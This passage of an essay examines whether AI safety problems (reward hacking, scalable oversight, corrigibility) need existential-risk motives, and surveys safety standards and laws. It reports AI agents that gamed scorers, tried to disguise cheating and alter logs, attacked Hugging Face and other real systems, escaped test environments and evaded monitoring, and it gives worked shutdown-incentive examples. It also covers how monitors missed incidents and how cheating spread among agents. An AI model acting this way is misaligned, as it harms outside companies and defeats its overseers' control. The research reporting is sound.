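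exp(*r̂*₁) / (exp(*r̂*₁) + exp(*r̂*₂)).

For example, predicted totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. The agent learns to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare. With 700 human comparisons, the agent did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as one trained on the real reward. In less than an hour, people also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which it would be hard to write a reward function by hand.

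Christiano and colleagues had a different or additional motive. Several of them were already worried about powerful AI, and they connected the difficulty of writing reward functions to recent concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems*. Yet their examples of hard-to-specify tasks were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's and described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

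So the problem and the basic method did not come from concern about existential risk. That concern may have given a strong team at OpenAI and DeepMind a reason to develop the method further and sooner than anyone else. The advantage was probably small, because other researchers extended TAMER to deep neural networks later the same year, mainly to help agents learn faster. Concern about existential risk may have mattered more for the long-term aim. Christiano and colleagues hoped that learning from people would eventually be no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values.

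Their experiments also show how oversight can lead back to reward hacking. In one test they replaced the human judges with a program that preferred whichever clip earned more real reward, and collected its comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. It was maximising the predicted reward, which no longer matched the real one.

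All these methods assume that people can recognise good behaviour. Scalable oversight is hardest when they can't, even with plenty of time and money. For example, someone might need to judge a plan for running an economy, written by a system that understands economics far better than any human. One proposal for such problems is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. This proposal doesn't require a threat to humanity, but it does assume a system that people can't supervise directly. For years, the people who thought most about such systems were those who feared them.

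### Corrigibility

Corrigibility, which means that a system doesn't resist being corrected or switched off, is the clearest case of a problem that came from concern about superintelligence. Fox and the other safety engineers had no reason to ask whether a machine would resist an override. Omohundro and Bostrom had a reason to, because a system can't achieve most goals after someone has switched it off and so might try to prevent that.

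In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues turned this concern into a mathematical problem. They considered a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number representing how much an outcome is worth to the system. Its designers add a shutdown button and must decide how much utility the system gets if someone presses it. Burden and colleagues describe how three natural choices fail, and the reasons can be illustrated with invented numbers.

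Suppose the system expects a utility of 10 from continuing its task. If shutdown is worth only 2, the system loses 8 whenever someone presses the shutdown button, so it has a reason to disable the button or hide whatever would make people press it. If shutdown is worth 15, the system gains 5 when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to frighten people into pressing it.

The obvious repair, making the system indifferent to shutdown, can lead it to take bad gambles. When someone presses the button, the system receives exactly the utility it would expect if nobody pressed it. Suppose it can choose between its ordinary task, worth 10, and a gamble with a 10% chance of earning 50 and a 90% chance of earning nothing. The gamble is worth only 5 on average, so the system should choose the task. But it can arrange for people to press the button whenever the gamble fails. The button then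 stays unpressed only when the gamble earns 50, so the system also receives 50 when someone presses it. The gamble now appears to be worth 50, and the system takes it.

The shutdown problem can be stated in terms of a button, a set of actions and some utilities, without mentioning extinction. A warehouse robot could have the same incentives to interfere with its off button, and its owner would want to be able to stop it. Amodei and colleagues mentioned shutdown only briefly in 2016, calling it "an interesting problem in its own right".

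Existential risk explains why anyone studied corrigibility so early. The owner of a warehouse robot can cut its power or stand out of its way, so a perfect mathematical solution would help her little. The argument for corrigibility matters most for a system that could anticipate and block every attempt to stop it. Soares and colleagues assumed that the system maximises expected utility. Burden and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious that people behave this way, or clear that very intelligent machines would.

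### The incidents of 2026

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct it without much harm. By 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was finding reward hacking in its own tests. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded that models cheated even though they knew users did not intend it. In 2026 reward hacking damaged outside companies.

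In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. The agents searched together for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

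The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore tried to make their cheating look legitimate and to alter records of their actions. OpenAI had apparently not implemented that check. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

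Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its environment was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

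At first Anthropic mainly blamed the test conditions, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

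Anthropic calls the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents show that a system can do real damage while pursuing a test score, even if it isn't trying to take power from humanity.

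Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further experiment that connects this damage to training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree. Earlier in 2026, the company had discarded three days of training on another model because of signs of reward hacking, and had found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks. Even a company that cared only about its products would have a reason to fix these problems.

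The investigations also showed how difficult oversight has become. The METR and Redwood researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. One of its monitors, which checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The difficulty was that there was too much for people to read, since they could understand each of these events once somebody had pointed it out.

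### Cheating that spreads

The investigators found that hundreds of agents had cheated together, but this doesn't show that the agents led one another to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably discovered the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similarly uncertain case. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing what the theorem's symbols meant. The system automatically added such proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

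A researcher can separate the effect of seeing a cheat from an existing tendency to cheat only by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, then varied what other agents could see.

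| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Agents may have treated acceptance as permission. In one experiment, just telling single agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied rejected cheats. Agents could still learn from those cheats how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. Warnings from honest agents helped. Three rounds after cheating began to spread through the networks, 12% of agents were cheating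 if honest agents had posted warnings, compared with 30% if nobody had.

The results varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

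Vaid ran the experiments because teams of AI agents are increasingly used in software, science and finance. The theory behind them came from social psychology, which has found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. Vaid concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of misbehaviour. A company could reach that conclusion, and start testing its agents in groups, without considering extinction.

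### What the present harms change

These events have weakened the case that safety research needs existential risk as a motive. In 2015, someone who wanted to study systems that tamper with their own tests had to point mainly to theory, toy examples and the possible behaviour of future machines, but by the end of 2026 she could point to Hugging Face. Insurers, hospitals and software companies now have ordinary reasons to pay for work that once depended heavily on donors who feared extinction.

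But those donors and researchers can fairly reply that they were early. If everyone had waited for a company to suffer damage, there would have been less research to draw on when it happened. That is a reason to have had some people thinking about future systems, but people can work on the problems today without sharing their fear. Some of the early work, including TAMER and Goodhart's law, came from people with other concerns.

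The same incident can also increase concern about existential risk. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. A reader who disagrees about the future would still want test environments that agents can't escape and scorers they can't manipulate.

The five problems therefore depend on existential risk to different degrees.

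| Relation to existential risk | Problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Robustness | Statistics, econometrics and computer security supplied the methods, and ordinary failures supply the motive |
| Independent | Safe exploration | Robot designers need the same constrained problem, though an irreversible loss of control would make the limit much harder to check |
| Shared | Reward hacking | Economists and engineers found early cases, theorists of powerful AI studied tampering with rewards, and companies now suffer the consequences |
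| Hardest form assumes systems beyond human supervision | Scalable oversight | Learning from feedback began with robots and ordinary users, but the methods fail when people can't recognise a good result |
| Hardest form assumes systems beyond human supervision | Corrigibility | Concern about superintelligence produced the problem, and simple physical controls are often enough for weaker machines |

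Even the last two problems can be stated without mentioning extinction. A system that people can't supervise might ruin a bank, or give its owner bad advice for years, without threatening anyone's survival. Researchers working on these problems need to take very capable AI seriously, and many people who take it seriously also fear extinction. But a person could expect such systems to arrive soon, think humanity would survive their failures, and still want to know how to check their work and switch them off.

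## What would safety work miss if it ignored existential risk?

A researcher can work on all five problems without thinking about extinction, but she still has to decide which comes first and when a result is good enough. In the earlier example, a bank was about to accept a coding agent that cheats on one task in a thousand. If safety work needs existential risk for its content, there should be cases where the bank would accept an AI system that it shouldn't. People who believe such cases exist rely mainly on four arguments.

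### Failures that nobody can learn from

Manufacturers can change an aircraft's design after a crash, but nobody could use the lessons of human extinction. Safe exploration involves a similar problem, because some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. The philosopher Price (2023) observes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that hospitals and airlines can write checklists for familiar risks because they have experience of them, but that nobody has experience of a new risk.

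Learning from accidents has worked well for most technologies, as Nielsen (2025) admits in *ASI existential risk* even though he thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) could end humanity. Asbestos and leaded petrol did great damage before governments acted, but he says that for each case like these there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. He objects that institutions can adapt to AI this way only if it improves slowly enough, and that experts can misjudge what is coming, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

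The best reply is that smaller failures usually come before large ones. The AI break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, and the companies learned from them. People can also identify some dangers before any accident. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Nielsen describes how researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work.

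Studying small failures helps prevent an existential catastrophe only if the two are alike. A company that corrects its model whenever it catches the model cheating learns only about the cheating it can detect. A system capable of taking control permanently would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so its first visible failure might come too late to correct. Warnings can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after that date.

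So someone has to study some failures before they happen. That is a strong argument against relying on trial and error, but it applies to any accident too terrible to allow as an experiment, including many that humanity would survive.

### Methods that stop working

A safety method may work only because the systems researchers test it on are limited in some way. Training from human feedback, for example, works only while people can recognise a wrong answer. If the model becomes better at sounding right than people are at checking, the same training rewards convincing mistakes, and researchers can't foresee this from good results with the weaker model. Critch and Krueger warned that such methods could create a false sense of security. They consider the question of which methods will carry over to stronger systems an important source of research problems.

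Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, drew a related distinction in his 2022 essay *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. ChatGPT had just appeared, and it often made up facts and defended them when users objected. Christiano was glad that researchers could try alignment methods on such faults. But his main reason for working on alignment was to prevent an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, and he feared the public would come to equate alignment with making chatbots inoffensive. A company can stop its chatbot from insulting people without learning whether a later system will be honest about things nobody can check.

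Researchers can get some evidence on this question from present systems. In an approach called sandwiching, people who know little about medicine might supervise a model that knows more, and doctors then judge whether the supervision worked. If it didn't, the researchers have found a weakness in the method before anyone uses it on a system that no doctor can judge. This would also help a bank, which doesn't want to buy a safeguard that fails when the model is next upgraded.

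The bank and Christiano would differ mainly about timing. The bank can reasonably wait until a more capable agent is on sale, test the safeguard again, and keep the old agent if the test fails. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could be permanent needs to know whether the safeguard will work before anyone builds the system. If she also expects AI to become very capable, her fear of extinction gives her a reason to fund research years before a customer would.

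### Safety research that makes AI more capable

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika gave researchers a guide for judging how their work affects existential risk. They drew much of it from ordinary hazard analysis, but they also asked whether a project improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that makes a model somewhat more reliable and much more powerful could leave people in greater danger, because the model can do more damage when it fails.

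Hendrycks, Mazeika and others later looked for this problem in safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then measured how closely the results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely with it, and with the amount of computing power that developers had used in training. A company could therefore build a larger model and advertise its better "safety" results as safety research, which the paper calls safetywashing.

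Suppose models with a capability score of 60 usually get 50% on a test of truthfulness, and models with a score of 80 usually get 78%. A company raises its model's capability score from 60 to 80, and its truthfulness result rises from 50% to 80%. The company can report a gain of 30 points, but 28 of them would be expected from the increase in capability. Only the other 2 could be due to work on truthfulness.

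Nielsen's broader complaint is that much alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities and does nothing about how people will use them. He also argues that developers can reuse the techniques behind a safe model to build a less safe one more cheaply. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. If that remains possible, making one company's model safe doesn't protect the public from models that other people have altered.

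A safety benchmark may still measure something people care about even if its scores rise as models become more capable. For example, a hospital is safer when a more capable diagnostic model misses fewer tumours. A better criticism of such benchmarks is that companies will improve capability anyway, so people with a limited safety budget should spend it elsewhere. Any funder could accept that criticism without considering extinction.

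But the hospital and someone who fears a loss of control would disagree about whether greater capability is itself a danger. Both expect a more capable system to make fewer mistakes. The person who fears a loss of control also expects it to be harder to stop, so she would reject some projects that the hospital would gladly fund. This difference in content is real, but it doesn't require a fear of extinction, because a government worried about cyberattacks or engineered viruses would also count some capabilities as hazards.

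### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. He argued that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the doomsday as confidently as the stakes required, though he took no position on how likely it was.

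Price borrows part of the argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be worse. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both places, who has to prove their case depends on which error is more serious. Price concludes that on AI, the burden of proof falls on those who want to set existential risk aside, even though some of them are experts.

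A simple calculation shows how severity lowers the bar. Suppose a study costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of finding a way to halve some risk, and that a government values preventing a death at $10 million. If the disaster would kill *D* people and has probability *p*, the study is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.01 × 0.5 × *D* × $10 million > $10 million,

or *p* > 200/*D*. For an accident that kills 50 people, the study isn't worth the money even if the accident is certain. For a disaster that kills a million, it is worth it if the probability is above 1 in 5,000. For one that kills all eight billion people, the bar is 1 in 40 million.

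Critics can object that this bar is too low to be useful. Nobody knows how to distinguish a danger with a probability of 1 in 10 million from one that can't happen, and an imaginative person can think of any number of such dangers. Price answers that we should listen to experts. That helps a good deal with AI, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. But the principle is hardly needed at 5%, because people take precautions against much less severe dangers at those odds.

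False alarms can also do harm. If Bostrom is right that superintelligent medicine could greatly extend people's lives, then many people would die too early with every year of unnecessary delay. Policymakers would have to compare two serious errors, and they couldn't settle the question by placing the burden of proof on one side. This objection is stronger against stopping AI development than against a $10 million study, which delays nothing.

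Price also suggests a very crude upper limit, based on air travel, on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each new model counts as a flight and companies release 100 a year, the limit allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If each conversation counts and people have a billion a day, it allows 100 extinctions a day.

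### What testing can show

Safety regulators have thought more carefully about such limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, extended a way of judging risks used in the nuclear industry to all other industries. It proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

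Suppose an operator wanted to show by testing alone that a system meets this limit. If the chance of failure in any one trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. To get this below 1 in 5,000, the operator needs *n* = 15,000 years of operation without a failure. That could be 1,000 identical plants for 15 years, provided the plants fail independently of one another.

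NASA's space shuttles had fewer trials. They flew 24 times without a loss before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Those flights alone could rule out only failure rates above about 12%. According to Price, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record couldn't settle the disagreement. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

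To extend HSE's limit to extinction, one could scale it in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion is 160 million times 50, so the limit becomes

(1/5,000) ÷ 160,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1.25 in a trillion a year. Demonstrating that by testing would take 2.4 trillion years of operation without a failure, more than 170 times the age of the universe.

This scaling is only an illustration, and there are good reasons to dispute it. HSE's limit is for industrial accidents, and HSE didn't propose extending it this way. Some people would want the limit to fall faster than the number of deaths rises, since they consider one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one each. Others will say that nobody lives by such a standard. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. That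 is 8 million times the scaled limit, and governments still keep nuclear weapons. The calculation also ignores any good the AI might do. But even a far more generous limit, 1 in a million a year, would take 3 million years of testing.

Aircraft engineers already have this problem with accidents that kill a few hundred people. Aviation rules in the United States and Europe call for a failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340,000 years to show that. Engineers instead test the parts and use the results to calculate the risk to the whole aircraft. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can check each system's failure rate with 300,000 hours of tests.

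This reasoning assumes that safeguards fail independently. The joint that failed on *Challenger* had a backup seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. AI could pose a further problem, because a capable system whose goal was to get past two safeguards could search for an action that defeats both. It might also recognise tests and behave well in them, in which case even a trillion successful trials would provide little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. A safety researcher who considers this possibility will want different evidence, such as evidence about what the model is trying to do.

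### The evidence for Anthropic's models

Anthropic now publishes long arguments that its models are safe enough. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, one of its main claims is that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

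Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

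The three researchers described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's checks.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops working when models improve. METR (2025) relied partly on the same argument when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. If both trends continue, reviewers will have less reason to think that models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and will find it harder to check whether they are.

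A period without a major incident is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence about rare ones. In a March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew some of its confidence from several weeks of use without such an incident. After a month without a catastrophe, the rule of 3/*n* excludes only rates above three a month, however many conversations people had. More conversations lower the maximum rate per conversation, but they also give the model more chances to fail.

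METR asks for an argument that would justify confidence in advance. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that anyone can yet meet such a standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are mostly too imprecise to verify. She wants outside investigators to gather much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

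### Would a smaller catastrophe be enough?

Anthropic and METR argue that testing and a clean record aren't enough, but their arguments are about *catastrophic* risk and don't depend on extinction. The nuclear and aviation industries also developed demanding standards for accidents that would leave nearly everyone alive. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that handle dangerous substances, tells inspectors that a company may have to spend more on precautions when an accident could mean "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

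People who worry about extinction often accept that research on it overlaps with research on lesser catastrophes. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand for both kinds of disaster, since what people learn about one helps with the other. Critch and Krueger also saw the overlap, but they wrote about extinction rather than all global catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. These are sensible reasons for choosing a topic, but they don't imply that research on lesser catastrophes would miss anything.

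A more serious worry is that people who consider only their own losses will stop investing in safety too early. Suppose a bank is worth $10 billion, and its new agent has a 1 in a million chance each year of causing a disaster that ruins the bank and kills everyone. The bank can lose at most $10 billion, so its average loss from this danger is $10,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The same danger causes an average of 8,000 deaths a year, so the bank would be satisfied with an agent that nobody else should accept. Critch and Krueger quote a similar point from Jason Matheny, who calls extinction risks market failures because nobody who pays to reduce them gets a noticeable benefit.

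But the bank would make the same mistake about a disaster that killed one billion people, because it still couldn't lose more than $10 billion. It ignores harm to outsiders, which is why governments regulate many businesses, though not always fully. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE had a policy of not forcing companies to reduce a risk that mattered only because of the number of people it could kill at once. It asked them to take cheap precautions voluntarily instead. Even a regulator that takes large accidents seriously can therefore do less about them than its own principles suggest, which is a reason for somebody to keep arguing that the worst outcomes deserve attention.

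### What only existential risk adds

Unlike other catastrophes, extinction would leave no future generations. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. One would halve a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, which saves 50,000 lives on average. The other would halve a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, which saves 40,000 on average. A funder who counts only the deaths should choose the first project.

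Suppose that, without extinction, humanity would survive for another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives, and the second project would preserve an average of 500 million of them. A funder who counts those lives will choose the second project by a huge margin. Many people deny that never being born is a loss to anyone, and nobody knows how long humanity will last. But ignoring existential risk could reverse the priorities of a funder who cares about future generations.

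Extinction also rules out recovery. After a disaster that killed 10 million people, the survivors could find its cause and change the rules to make a second one less likely. Governments can also prepare by storing food and vaccines or keeping essential services independent of AI. These preparations can work well against a catastrophe that leaves survivors but be useless against extinction, so someone who considers both will put more of their effort into prevention.

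Recovery also matters to people who don't care about distant generations, because humanity could lose control of its future without anyone dying. Critch and Krueger include the economic displacement of people and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could lead to an existential disaster. For example, companies and ministries could hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide well. After 30 years, the systems might begin to run things in ways that people dislike, when nobody has the skill or the authority to take the decisions back. This outcome would not breach HSE's limit, which counts only deaths. It might not meet a threshold of $100 billion in damage either, since the economy could be growing throughout.

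The bank in this story would have been right to be satisfied every year, because its agent passed the tests, made money and harmed no customer. To see the danger, someone would have had to ask whether people could still reverse all these decisions together, and the bank's hazard analysis didn't require anyone to ask that. Anthropic's report treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, so at least one company has begun to make the distinction.

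Someone can study an existential risk without calling it one. People have worried about permanent power for as long as there have been tyrants, and a constitutional lawyer might study the loss of human control over AI as a threat to democracy. She would still be studying a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is existential risk by Bostrom's definition. The claim about content is therefore strongest for lasting disempowerment, which can develop without the deaths and damage that would alert an ordinary safety engineer.

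## Do laws, standards and safety institutes presuppose existential risk?

Legislators, regulators and companies have to write down which harms they want to prevent, because somebody will later decide whether a product complies. Their documents can therefore show whether everyday safety work depends on the premise that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If a document does depend on it, an official who is certain the premise is false should want to delete some of the document's clauses.

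### Cars and aircraft

The main standards for AI in vehicles do not presuppose existential risk. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with injuries caused by AI components in road vehicles. A component can be dangerous because it breaks, or because it works as designed but isn't good enough, like a camera system that misses pedestrians in the dark. The manufacturer has to work out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and combine the evidence in a documented argument.

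UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers self-driving cars and other products that operate without human supervision. A company following the standard writes a safety case, as Fox recommended for hospital software, and an independent assessor looks for gaps in it. The standard sets no required number of test miles and no maximum accident rate. The company also has to keep checking its claims after the product goes on sale. If the company claims in its safety case that a car detects pedestrians in time, a late detection counts against that claim even if nobody gets hurt.

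Aviation engineers traditionally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, which they can't do for the numbers inside a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance" in its 2024 guidance. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the model will perform on inputs it wasn't trained on. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so applicants also have to consider whether pilots can understand the system's output. When aviation regulators call a failure "catastrophic", they mean that it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

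These standards don't need to assume existential risk, partly because each system they cover has a narrow use. Engineers can list the conditions in which a car will drive and the ways it might hit someone, but nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose model that answers medical questions, writes software and helps train its successor. Legislators who wanted to regulate such models had to decide which possible harms the law would cover.

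### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenues above $500 million. The enacted text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

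- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

To keep all of this, the official would only have to believe that a model might escape someone's control and contribute to 51 deaths or serious injuries, which is a much weaker premise than human extinction.

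Some of the law's other duties apply before anyone dies. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and their published safety frameworks must cover models that circumvent oversight. A legislator could vote for these duties because she fears a cyberattack from inside an AI company.

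The definition changed as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives a threshold of more than 100 people, while its later analysis gives 50. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the earlier version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law mentions only a single incident. So the law now covers smaller disasters, but it may no longer cover harm that builds up over many separate events.

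New York's RAISE Act ended up very similar to California's law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 set a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

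### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

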